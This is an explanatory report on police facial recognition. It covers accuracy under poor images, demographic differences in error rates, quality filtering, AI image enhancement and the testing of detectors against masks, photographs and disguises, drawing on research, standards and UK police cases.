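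*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) compares how one commercial system in forensic use performs on different types of image. Geradts, a researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 synthetic people, placed them in everyday scenes and turned the pictures into CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide. He also simulated video from six types of camera. For each type of image, he set the threshold so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different people gave a false match.

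| Type of image | Misses | Ancestry group with most false matches, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Good-quality everyday scenes | 13.2% | Afro-Caribbean, 3.7 times |
| CCTV stills | 17.1% | Afro-Caribbean, 3.4 times |
| Simulated video | 44.0% | Indonesian, 2.5 times |

These rates come from comparing one image with another, so they don't translate directly into TPIR for a search. Part of the 13.2% may come from the image editor changing people's faces. The sharp rise from stills to video is more informative. AdaFace KP-RPE, a newer open-source network, did best on the CCTV stills by the study's main accuracy measure but still missed 44.5% on video.

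### Do poor images widen the gaps between groups?

A system normally uses one threshold for everybody, so a group whose members get higher scores against each other has more false matches. This happens with good images too. In a NIST example with high-quality, visa-like probes, FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

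The makeup of the database explains some of this. It held about 94,000 East Asian, 28,000 Eastern European and 11,000 West African women. If most false matches are with women from the same region, the gap per comparison works out at about 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women, using the scaling rule for database size. West African women were therefore affected nearly as badly, but this was less visible because the database held fewer of them.

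Cuellar and colleagues found that false matches were generally more common for Black people, especially Black women, and often least common for white men. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse. Misses were most common for Asian and Black women, and those gaps widened as image quality fell. If that holds for real faces, blurred footage would reduce the inequality in false matches but increase it in misses. However, a database of 167 faces that matches the US population includes only about 20 Black people, and the labels come from software.

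The synthetic faces may also distort the results. When Geradts generated his synthetic people, he had to remove 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. An image generator that draws some groups with less variety will produce extra false matches within those groups, regardless of the recognition software. Using a second generator roughly halved one of his measures of the gap between groups.

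He therefore repeated the tests on real faces. On his synthetic passport photographs the groups had hardly differed, but on CCTV stills and video false matches had been two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces. The results on real faces gave less reason to blame image quality. With seven open-source systems and ordinary photographs, the group with the most false matches had 2.8 to 3.6 times as many as the group with the fewest. After he degraded the photographs to CCTV quality, it had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many. White faces had far fewer false matches than average in both of his collections of real faces with known identities, but Black faces had 0.72 times the average rate in one collection and 1.63 times in the other.

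There is strong evidence that false match rates differ between groups, but only weak evidence that poor images widen these differences. A larger effect on misses is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the synthetic experiment by Cuellar and colleagues. The study by Pangelinan and colleagues can't settle the question because all its photographs show Black men.

### How to draw a degradation curve

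A degradation curve shows how TPIR and FPIR change as one property of the image gets worse. An evaluator can produce one as follows:

1. Recruit people from each demographic group and take a reference photograph and, on another day, a clear probe photograph. Keep some people out of the database for the non-mated searches.
2. Choose one factor, such as the number of pixels between the eyes, and make versions of every probe at, say, 60, 40, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6 and 5 pixels. Leave everything else unchanged.
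3. Set the threshold that the police intend to use and keep it for every version.
4. Run all the searches through the complete system, including the step that finds the face.
5. For each group, plot TPIR and FPIR against the number of pixels, with confidence intervals. FPIR needs a logarithmic scale because its values are small.

The steps should be closest together where the curve is steepest. In the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, acceptance at the fixed threshold fell from 33% to 1% between six and five pixels, but they tested no version between six pixels and the original. Their results therefore can't show where the decline begins, which a police force would want to know when choosing a camera position.

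Evaluators have to count faces that the software fails to find as misses. Leaving them out would remove the worst images and make the curve look too flat. In its default setting, the commercial system that Geradts tested found no usable face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces. This fell to 3.3% after he lowered the minimum distance required between the eyes. Cuellar and colleagues avoided these failures by forcing the software to compute a template from every picture, but a police system might discard many of those pictures.

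Group results need large samples. With 400 mated people in a group and a TPIR of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about four percentage points either way. By the rule of three, showing that FPIR is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people in each group with no false matches. Testers can use the same people at every step, which also makes changes along the curve easier to detect. NIST summarises differences between groups by dividing the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, but this ratio is undefined if any group has no errors.

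A second curve, with the threshold re-tuned at each step, shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold and how much from missing information. The evaluator should also repeat part of the test with degraded reference images. Combining factors such as blur and a turned head quickly multiplies the number of test images, since eight levels of one and five of the other make 40 versions of every probe. It therefore makes sense to choose the combinations that occur most often in the force's footage.

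### Why artificial blur is only a stand-in

Degrading clear photographs lets the evaluator know exactly what has changed. In real footage, a distant face also tends to be badly lit, turned away and heavily compressed, so it's hard to tell which problem caused a miss. But police have to search with images that combine these problems, and two mild problems together may lower accuracy more than either does alone.

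Artificial damage also looks different from real damage. Cuellar and colleagues simulated movement by smearing the whole picture evenly and horizontally, but a person walking past a camera also turns and moves up and down. They imitated low resolution by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again into square blocks, whereas many cameras smooth and sharpen their pictures. To vary the pose, they used a program that redrew each face from a new angle. Even the version it was meant to leave unchanged differed slightly from the original, so they had to adjust the curve for pose.

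The resulting error can be in either direction. A blurred mugshot still has even lighting and a face turned to the camera, which makes the test too easy. Square blocks or other patterns absent from a network's training data could make it too hard.

Geradts used simulated CCTV stills to work out how strongly a given score supports a match, then tested the result on 130 people photographed by surveillance cameras at distances of 1.0 to 4.2 metres. The error was an encouraging 0.020, on a measure where zero is perfect, compared with 0.018 for a version based on the real surveillance images. The method worked this well only after he adjusted the scores using a set of other faces. He chose that combination after trying several, so it needs confirmation on other footage. The test also covered only short distances and mostly people of one ancestry.

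An evaluator can plot the curve using artificial images, then check a few points on it with real footage. To get that footage, the evaluator films known people with the force's own cameras, for example in daylight and after dark, and measures the pixels between their eyes. If TPIR at 20 pixels is 85% on artificial images but 60% on real ones, the artificial curve overstates accuracy at that site, and the force should rely on the lower figure.

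## Dealing with poor images before and during a search

Police can deal with poor images at several points, from setting up the camera to deciding whether a blurred still is worth searching. Acting early is usually more effective, because a better lens captures more of the face, while a filter can only discard poor images.

| Measure | Gain | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better camera position, lens or light | More detail in every face | Less ground covered; lamps and masts to pay for | Test walkers trigger alerts at noon but not after dark |
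| Minimum face size | No comparisons of tiny faces | A shorter zone of recognition | Many people pass without one usable frame |
| Choosing or combining frames | One bad frame matters less | A risk of mixing up two people | One track contains two different faces |
| Quality filter | Fewer false matches | Some wanted people go unchecked | TPIR rises for accepted faces but falls for all passers-by |
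| Reference image standard | Fewer false matches and misses | Some people have no acceptable photograph | Poor photographs still get onto the watchlist |
| Refusing a search | Fewer weak leads | Some victims lose a real lead | Auditors keep finding blurred probes |

### Camera, lens and light

The size of a face in the picture depends on the lens and the distance:

pixels across the face = image width in pixels × face width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(θ/2))

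Here θ is the lens's horizontal angle of view. If a camera's image is 3,840 pixels wide, a 15 cm wide face is 60 pixels wide at about 18 metres with a 30° lens. With a 90° lens, the person must be within 4.8 metres for the face to be at least that wide. However, the 30° lens covers only 2.7 metres of pavement at a distance of 5 metres, so people can walk past close to the camera without entering the picture.

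Camera height involves a similar compromise. A camera on a 4-metre mast can film over the front row of a crowd, but it films a face 5 metres away at a downward angle of about 26°. At 15 metres the angle is only 9°, which is another reason to use a narrow lens and film people from further away.

Longer exposures increase motion blur. Someone who crosses the view at walking pace moves 2.8 cm in a fiftieth of a second, or about 11 pixels if their face is 60 pixels wide. A five-hundredth of a second cuts the smear to about one pixel but lets in a tenth of the light, so after dusk the force needs lamps or has to accept a noisier picture. Pointing the camera at oncoming people also helps, because they move less across the picture.

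The site can matter more than the software settings. In *Equality impact assessment*, an Essex Police document, Jennings (2026) reports that the National Physical Laboratory's best result for Corsight was a TPIR of 93%, at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July 2022, and its worst was 84%, at Oxford Circus three weeks earlier. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have raised the TPIR by only 1.7 percentage points. Crowds and sunlight may explain part of the nine-point gap, so a force can't attribute all of it to camera position. A force can test the effect of position by sending the same staff past two camera positions on the same day.

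### Minimum face size and choice of frames

In 2025 Essex Police raised the minimum size of a live face from 50 to 60 pixels. If that refers to the width of the face, a system using the 30° lens above would start comparing people with the watchlist at 18 metres instead of 21.5. At walking pace, that would lose about two and a half seconds of video. The loss hardly matters for someone who keeps walking towards the camera, but someone who turns into a shop at 20 metres would never be compared. Officers would also have less time to react.

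A system that captures many frames of one passer-by can keep only the highest match score, as Corsight's software does. This helps when one frame happens to be sharp, but it also gives every passer-by dozens of chances to be mistaken for someone on the watchlist. Consecutive frames are very alike, so they increase false alerts much less than the same number of unrelated images would.

Another method averages the templates from k frames. If one frame scores s against the right reference image and the errors in different frames are independent, the averaged template scores

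s / √(s² + (1 − s²)/k)

In the simplified model of the previous section, heavy blur gives a score of s = 0.45. Averaging the templates from ten frames would raise it to 0.85, but if the same blur pulls all ten templates in the same direction, the score stays at 0.45. Averaging therefore helps against random noise and changing expressions but does little about a badly focused camera. It can also fail in a dense crowd, when the software loses track of one person and adds frames of another.

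### How quality scores are made and tested

A system that chooses between frames needs a way to compare their quality. ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard on face image quality, covers properties such as pose, lighting, resolution, sharpness, expression and obstructions. The German Federal Office for Information Security publishes OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), free software that implements the standard. It gives each picture an overall score, along with separate scores for particular defects, such as the presence of more than one face, so that an operator can see what to fix.

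Developers make overall scores in two main ways. They train a model on human judgements, such as which of two faces is clearer, or they derive the score from a recognition network. One method of the second kind, SER-FIQ, computes the template several times with random parts of the network switched off and gives the picture a high score if the template hardly changes. Another, MagFace, trains the network to produce longer templates for faces that are easier to recognise, and uses the template's length as the score. Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance*, object that deriving scores from recognition networks is circular, since these networks are least reliable on the pictures that need assessing. However, the score is supposed to predict how well a recognition network will do, so some dependence on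 one is hard to avoid.

NIST's quality evaluation tests how well image quality scores predict recognition performance. The usual test is to discard the lowest-scoring pictures and see how quickly the errors disappear. For example, if 100 of 1,000 same-person comparisons fail and those 100 have the lowest quality scores, discarding them leaves no errors. If the scores don't predict failures at all, discarding the lowest-scoring 100 leaves about 90 failures among the other 900, so the miss rate is still 10%. A buyer should ask for a curve showing how the miss rate changes as more pictures are discarded, measured with the recognition software the police will use, and for a second curve showing false matches.

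Ibrahim and colleagues, who include staff of Dubai Police, filmed about 600 volunteers walking past a CCTV camera and labelled the frames as good or bad. Their model uses only the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, rescaled to the size of the face. It can detect a turned head but has no direct measure of blur, darkness or distance. Its results matched the human labels 96.67% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 images, with three classified wrongly.

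On the same images, MagFace, which OFIQ uses for its overall score, was right only 12% of the time. The opposite choice would have been right 88% of the time, so the researchers may have read MagFace's scale backwards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against MagFace.

The most striking result is that filtering cut the share of same-person comparisons that failed from 13.19% to 0.04%. But the 0.04% covers only pictures that passed the filter, and the results table gives neither the share of pictures discarded nor the false matches. If the filter discarded half the pictures, only about 50% of all same-person comparisons would succeed, down from 87% without it. Filtering would still be worthwhile if every person had another frame that passed, but the loss would be serious if police had only a single CCTV still.

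### A filter that removes false matches and wanted people

This invented example again uses a crowd of 30,000 with 20 people on the watchlist. Half of the crowd and half of the listed people pass after dusk, and the camera never gets a good frame of them. The watchlist includes some old, low-resolution photographs, so poor live images cause more false matches than good ones. TPIR is 90% for good images and 50% for poor ones, and FPIR is 1 in 7,500 for good images and 1 in 2,500 for poor ones. The filter rejects every poor image.

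| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Listed people missed | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14 | 8 | 6 | 64% |
| Filter | 9 | 2 | 11 | 82% |

The filter prevents six wrong alerts, but it also makes the system miss five wanted people it would otherwise have identified. A supplier who counts only accepted faces could report that TPIR rose from 70% to 90%. TPIR actually fell from 70% to 45% when calculated over everyone who passed the camera, including people whose images the filter rejected.

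Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how a force weighs mistaken stops against missed people. If officers stop half of the people wrongly flagged, the filter prevents three mistaken stops. It does more harm than good if the two errors count equally, but if a mistaken stop counts three times as much as a missed person, the benefit outweighs the harm by nine to five. The force should also compare the filter with a higher match threshold that removes the same six wrong alerts, since that might lose fewer wanted people.

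Replacing the poor photographs on the watchlist may be better than either option, because it could prevent many of the wrong alerts without ignoring everyone who passes after dark. When the watchlist photographs are clear, blurred live images mainly cause misses, so a filter would have few false matches to remove.

### Reference photographs and the Essex false alerts

On 19 October 2024, Essex Police deployed LFR in Southend with 1,322 people on the watchlist. The system scanned 39,401 faces and produced five alerts, one of which led officers to approach the wrong person. According to Jennings, the force found that someone had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph, and concluded that the low resolution had caused the false alert.

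That explanation is plausible, especially if the passer-by's face was also small or blurred, because two images can resemble each other just because both are poor. In the force's check, staff replayed the footage against the same watchlist at different thresholds. At 0.40 the system flagged nine people: the five from the live deployment and four more who appeared, though not conclusively, to be on the watchlist. This is useful evidence about missed people, but it does not directly test the thumbnail explanation. For that, the force needed to replay the footage with the original photograph in place of the thumbnail, and Jennings does not mention such a test.

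Corsight then changed the software to block images below a certain quality. In August 2025 Essex had three more false alerts in nine days:

- On 18 August, the reference image was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the new check should have blocked.
- On 23 August, the file was 9 kilobytes and the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold of 55. The two people looked alike.
- On 26 August, the file was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended size, and the score was 75.46. It showed a missing child in profile, and again the two people looked very similar.

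The force paused deployments on 26 August. Besides raising the minimum size of live faces, it now requires reference faces to be at least 100 pixels wide. This is a better rule than one based on file size, since a large file can contain a tiny face. It would probably have excluded the thumbnail and the 1.9-kilobyte image, but probably not the profile picture, which no reasonable minimum width would have excluded. A limit on head angle might have excluded it, but the child was at high risk, and a family may have no better photograph. One solution is to keep such a picture on the list with a warning to operators, as Essex may already do for people whose faces have changed.

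These were the only four false alerts in 76 deployments up to February 2026. Jennings doesn't say how many poor photographs on those watchlists caused no false alert, so the cases can't show how much a poor reference photograph raises the risk.

Poor reference images can also make people impossible to find. A software problem led Police Scotland to capture custody photographs below the recommended minimum size, and further compression made the problem worse. Computer Weekly reports that facial searches of the Police National Database cannot use a sizeable portion of them as a result. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* dates the affected photographs from 2019 to 2024. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that 3,813 probe images were searched against the database. An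 officer whose search found nobody could not tell whether the offender had no custody photograph or had one the software couldn't use. A simple check is to compare the number of photographs in the database with the number of templates.

The review behind these reports urged extreme caution about trying to "uncompress" the photographs. The safe remedy is to go back to an original file or take a new photograph. Liberty Investigates reports that Paul Wiles, then the biometrics commissioner, had already warned in 2017 that uneven image quality risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations".

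### When to refuse a search

In a retrospective search, police have to work with whatever a witness's phone or a shop's camera recorded. Investigators send the image to a trained operator, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*, and this is a natural point to reject a poor one.

An inspection published on 11 November 2026 suggests that this safeguard is unreliable. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains that the government had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to examine retrospective searches because testing had found bias. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage, reports that auditors found users had uploaded blurred images and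 images containing several faces, but it does not say how many.

Blur mostly makes the right person harder to find, but when a picture contains several faces, the software may search for the wrong person, such as a bystander or the victim. If it identifies that person correctly, a test of the algorithm would count the result as a success. The operator can prevent this mistake by cropping the image to one face and recording which person the investigator meant.

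Weak probes are more dangerous if investigators trust the results too much. The inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, heavy reliance on a result led to inappropriate action. They also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, says in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police don't always log their searches. Without a log, nobody can check later whether a wrongful arrest began with a bad image.

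CaraComp, citing HMICFRS, reports 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Those matches may have been wrong, so the 74% is not a success rate. The 76,000 or so searches that returned no match don't measure how often the system failed, because many of the people searched for may not have been in the database.

A strict rule against searching poor images would lose some correct leads, since Pangelinan and colleagues got some even from faces with only five pixels between the eyes. A force could instead run such searches but mark the results as weak and require independent evidence before anyone contacts a possible match. If it refuses a search, it should log the reason and keep the image where the law allows. Once other evidence has solved some of those cases, the force can run the refused images and count how many would have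 led to the right person.

### Can AI enhancement rescue a poor image?

An operator might try to sharpen a blurred still with AI instead of rejecting it. Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, as part of a project between the University of Bradford and Dubai Police. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that builds a realistic picture from random noise. They guided it with the damaged photograph and a written instruction to preserve the person's identity.

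The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs. The researchers damaged one photograph of each person in seven ways, enhanced it, and used ArcFace at a fixed threshold to compare it with another photograph of the same person. They reported that enhancement raised recognition from 29.1% to 84.5%.

| Damage | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
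| Colour shift | 85.7% | 100% |
| Photographed from a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Random black and white dots | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| General blur | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated compression | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Low resolution | 0% | 71.4% |

The reported averages include undamaged photographs, which scored 100% both before and after enhancement. For the seven kinds of damage alone, the average rose from 21.1% to 82.3%. With the undamaged photographs included, the average before enhancement works out at 31.0%, not the reported 29.1%.

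The size of the test is also doubtful. Ugail and colleagues describe using two different photographs of each of 3,000 people, but only 1,680 people in the collection have more than one photograph. Every percentage in the table is also a multiple of 1/21, which would be very unlikely with 3,000 people but expected with 21. If the test used 21 people, the 71.4% for low resolution would mean 15 of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 86%. The published interval for the overall improvement is less than three percentage points wide.

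The study does not report a false match rate. It gives a precision of 0.981 after enhancement, which would normally mean that 98.1% of reported matches were right, but it describes no comparisons between different people. Without those, readers cannot tell whether enhancement made the faces more similar to the right person's face or to faces in general.

The gain from enhancement is also hard to interpret without a comparison against a lower threshold. Pangelinan and colleagues got most six-pixel faces accepted just by lowering the threshold, though with more false matches. Enhancement may likewise have raised scores that were too low for the original threshold. Comparing the two methods at the same FPIR would show whether enhancement finds more of the right people.

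The main objection to generative tools is that they invent detail. Many different faces look the same in a picture that is small and blurred enough, so the tool has to pick one plausible face. This could be worse than blur. In the previous section's simplified model, if enhancement replaces heavy blur with the features of an invented face, the template would still score 0.45 against the right person but 0.89 against anyone with the invented face. In a database of more than 16 million records, somebody may well come close to that face.

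Enhancement may still be useful. The rise from 0% to 71.4% for low-resolution pictures suggests that they still contained information about the person, unless the model recognised some famous faces from its training. A convincing test would use real CCTV stills and include people who are not in the database. Evaluators could also enhance each still ten times from different random starting points. If the searches return ten different people, the model is supplying the features that decide the match.

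### Rules for edited images

According to Bot Mutiny, HMICFRS found no comprehensive statutory framework for facial recognition, so no dedicated statute settles when police may search with an edited, composite or AI-enhanced face. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator's 2026 audit called for retrospective search images to come from "appropriate sources" and for clear records of where personal information comes from. This leaves room for argument about enhanced images, which come partly from a camera and partly from a model.

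A force that writes its own rule could distinguish between edits by whether they add facial detail. Cropping, rotating or brightening a whole picture adds none. Painting in open eyes, mirroring one half of a face, combining features from several photographs and using a generative model all add it. A drawing based on a witness's description contains no detail recorded by a camera.

When an edit adds detail to an image, the operator should search with the original first, keep both versions, record the software and settings, and label every candidate found with the edited version. Staff should then check the candidates against the original only, because the invented features that produced a match would also seem to confirm it if staff used the edited version.

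## Testing against disguises, masks and fake faces

A better lens or lamp can't show the part of a face that someone has covered. The software may still recognise a person in a scarf from the eyes and forehead. If it doesn't, it may at least detect that a face is fake or partly hidden. Presentation attack detection (PAD), most of which developers built for phones and bank accounts, can reveal a mask but can't identify the person wearing it. A test for police therefore needs to cover both recognition and detection.

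### How software detects a fake face

| Method | Difference it relies on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Paper, screens and silicone lack the fine structure of skin | A sharp picture with many pixels on the face |
| Depth | A photograph is flat | Two cameras, or a sensor that projects light onto a nearby face |
| Infrared | Skin reflects infrared light differently from ink, glass and silicone | An infrared camera and usually a lamp close to the face |
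| Motion and pulse | A living face blinks, and its colour changes slightly with each heartbeat | Several seconds of steady, sharp video |
| Challenge and response | A photograph cannot turn its head on request | A person who follows instructions |

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) calls a presentation attack detection (PAD) method passive if it works on images alone and active if the person has to do something. It also distinguishes software that works on ordinary pictures from systems with extra sensors. An ordinary police camera allows only passive, software-based PAD.

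Distance weakens nearly every method in the table. The light from a small infrared lamp is 900 times weaker on a face 15 metres away than on one at 50 centimetres. At 15 metres, a depth sensor would have to detect that a nose is about two centimetres closer than the cheeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge*, point out that texture and pulse methods need high-quality images, while surveillance footage suffers from low resolution, motion blur and obstructions. Methods that require a person to blink on request are also impractical with passers-by.

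A realistic mask is harder to detect than a photograph, even at close range, because it has depth, turns with the wearer's head and leaves the wearer's own blinking eyes visible. Depth and challenge-and-response checks therefore work best against flat fakes, while detecting a mask depends mainly on distinguishing its material from skin.

### Four measures

The testing part of the PAD standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines two error rates for the detector alone:

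APCER = attacks classified as genuine ÷ all attacks with one type of object

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

The names stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Two more measures cover the complete identification system, including the steps that find and compare faces:

IAPIR = impostor attempts that return the targeted person ÷ all impostor attempts with one type of object

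CAPNIR = concealer attempts that do not return the concealer ÷ all concealer attempts with one type of object

These are the impostor attack presentation identification rate and the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate. The ISO/IEC standard on identifying passers-by refers to the same testing standard.

CAPNIR matters most to a police buyer, and it has two versions. Suppose people on a test watchlist make 100 disguised passes. The system names the right person in 40, names someone else in 3 and gives no alert in 57. CAPNIR is 60% if every failure to name the concealer counts, and 57% if only the passes without any alert count. The standard allows the second version because a concealer may want to avoid a human operator's attention, and even a wrong alert makes an officer look. Both versions count passes in which the software found no face as failures. An evaluator should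 state which version a figure uses.

CAPNIR includes people the system would have missed even without a disguise. If a system misses 11% of undisguised passes and 60% of disguised ones, its CAPNIR is 60%, but the disguise accounts for only 49 percentage points of that. After dusk, the same system might miss 50% of undisguised passes and 75% of disguised ones. CAPNIR would rise to 75%, but the disguise would account for only 25 points, and darkness would be the bigger problem.

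The two rates are comparable only if the same people walk past the same camera at the same match threshold. With 100 independent passes of each kind, the 49-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Why each type of disguise needs its own result

ISO/IEC illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems and ten types of fake, each presented 100 times. The first system detects every attempt with nine types and none with the tenth, so its average is 90%. The second detects 85% of each type. Despite the first system's better average, attackers who learn about the tenth type can defeat it every time. The standard therefore rates each type separately. To summarise a group of attacks that need similar skill and resources, it uses the APCER of the most successful type.

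An average also depends on the mix of objects the tester chose, so a supplier could improve it by adding a few hundred easy photographs. A good result does not carry over to untested materials, and new ones keep appearing. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), for example, presents a dataset for one of them.

If a tester makes 150 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/150, or 2%, by the rule of three. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), an industry standard for testing biometric logins, applies the same rule to false acceptances. But the 2% bound holds only if the attempts were independent and all used one type of object. If the tester made 15 attempts with each of ten types, the bound for any single type is 18%. If all 150 attempts used one type but only ten different masks, counting each mask once gives a bound of 26%.

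The tester's skill also affects the result. According to the standard, an APCER above zero proves only that an attack can work, and a more experienced tester might get a higher rate. A test report should therefore state how much practice the testers had and whether they could see the comparison scores while choosing their disguises.

### Results for photographs, masks and make-up

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine images. All the algorithms looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion, NIST's word for concealment. For each type of attack, the table shows the share that the best algorithm missed when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of genuine images.

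| Attack object | Images | Missed by best impersonation detector | Missed by best evasion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, with its edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, cropped to hide the edges | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type ("Type 4") | 619 | 13% | 62% |

Cropping the pictures made photographs harder to detect, so part of the success came from visible frames and hands. The disclosed rows make detection look better than it was overall, because NIST named only the attack types that several developers detected well. The best algorithm differed from row to row, and no single product achieved all the results in a column. The 0% for silicone masks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, or more if several images showed the same mask. Everyone in the pictures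 cooperated and was roughly centred.

Adding together the scores of four good algorithms usually gave better results than the best single algorithm. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still image.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products that check identity remotely using a selfie. In its 2024 demonstration, described in Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, two of six active systems detected every attack. But the six wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and most did so significantly more often with older people. The department also tested 15 passive systems against three classes of attack, from simple to sophisticated. They met the limit of 3% missed attacks in only 21 of 45 combinations of system and class, and less often as the attacks became more sophisticated.

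A later round, with results published in March 2026, showed a similar trade-off. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems met the limit for missed attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system missed no attacks but flagged 6% of genuine users.

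Results for impostors in realistic masks vary widely. *UiAs* (2026) tested masks of enrolled users on 12 models of phone and tablet, with 30 attempts to unlock each. The masks succeeded in 64% of attempts overall and in 37% to 83% on individual devices, while flat pictures failed. The researchers were arguing for their own detector, which uses wireless signals, so they had good reason to make convincing masks. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites an earlier test with custom silicone masks of eight people. At worst, the masks succeeded in 28% of attempts when the match threshold was set for a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, and none succeeded at 1 in 10,000.

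A stricter match threshold can stop some impostors, but it also makes it easier for people hiding their identity to avoid an alert, so a police force can't use the threshold to defend against both.

There is too little evidence on make-up to give a dependable rate, so a buyer who is worried about it has to commission a test. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) describes the detection of make-up worn as a disguise as underexplored, and criticises existing datasets for showing few people and often exaggerated or unrealistic make-up.

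None of these results is a CAPNIR for a police system. The best detector in NIST's test missed 5% of silicone masks, but recognition might still have failed to identify any of the wearers. A simpler and more useful experiment for a watchlist is to put listed volunteers in each type of disguise and count how often the system still finds them.

### What still works on vans, fixed cameras and phones

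A live facial recognition (LFR) van has the hardest task, because it films a moving crowd from several metres away. The best evidence comes from the 2023 challenge that Fang and colleagues organised. They filmed 101 people with seven surveillance cameras in 40 settings, by day and night. The attacks used masks, photographs and two patterns computed to mislead the software. The winning team's system mistook 5.07% of attacks for genuine faces (APCER) and 4.38% of genuine faces for attacks (BPCER).

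In a crowd of 30,000, that BPCER would produce about 1,300 false alarms, compared with the five false match alerts in the earlier example. If one person in the crowd wore a realistic mask, about one alarm in 1,400 would be right. The real figures would probably be worse, because the training and test images showed the same people, settings and types of mask, and differed only in quality. *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing* (2023), which introduced the dataset, also defines "long distance" generously, as anything over three metres.

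Police could instead run PAD only on faces that have already triggered a match alert. With 23 alerts per deployment, that would add about one false warning. It might expose an impostor, but not a successful concealer, who never triggers an alert. To catch concealers, police have to rely on software that recognises partly covered faces and on officers who notice something odd.

Fixed cameras offer more scope, because the installer can choose the lens and lighting and place the camera in a narrow passage. For *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection*, Igene, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) filmed volunteers at distances from 1 to 100 metres with a telephoto camera and a phone. They trained four networks to sort the footage into bare faces, fake faces and real faces with props such as wigs, glasses, hats and scarves. With the telephoto camera, the best network was right at least 98% of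 the time at every distance. With the phone, its accuracy fell from 99.5% at 1 metre to 93.9% at 75 metres, and the weakest network's fell to 64.9%.

The number of pixels on the face therefore matters more than distance. But the 600 mm lens that the researchers used from 50 metres upwards covers a strip less than two metres wide at 50 metres. It could suit a station gate or the top of a staircase, but not a shopping street. The test set also included only 26 people, who moved their heads slightly for the camera and were easier to film than a crowd walking past. At a gate where people pass within a metre or two, depth or infrared sensors might work as well, though a force would need to test them there.

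An officer's phone is the only one of the three that gets close enough for most methods to work. The officer can ask the person to turn their head or lower a scarf, and would notice if they held up a photograph. The remaining problems are realistic masks, heavy make-up and bad light.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how light affects false alarms, in which a system flags a genuine person as a fake. The study ran nine commercial passive systems on volunteers' selfies, taken with three models of phone. Seven systems kept false alarms below 3% on every phone in office light, but only one did in low light. One system flagged nobody in office light, but in low light it flagged 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22.

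A force should test presentation attack detection (PAD) at night and on the phones its officers will carry. Staff guided the test volunteers and retook poor pictures, so results could be worse with a reluctant person in the street. If PAD raises an alarm, the officer should take another photograph in better light before treating the person as a suspect.

In a retrospective search, police cannot ask the offender to lower a scarf. AI tools can fill in the covered part of a face, but *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026), which included photographs of masked senators among its images, concludes that the results are not suitable for identifying people. The software has to invent what the camera did not record, as it does with a blurred still.

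### Scarves, surgical masks and other lawful coverings

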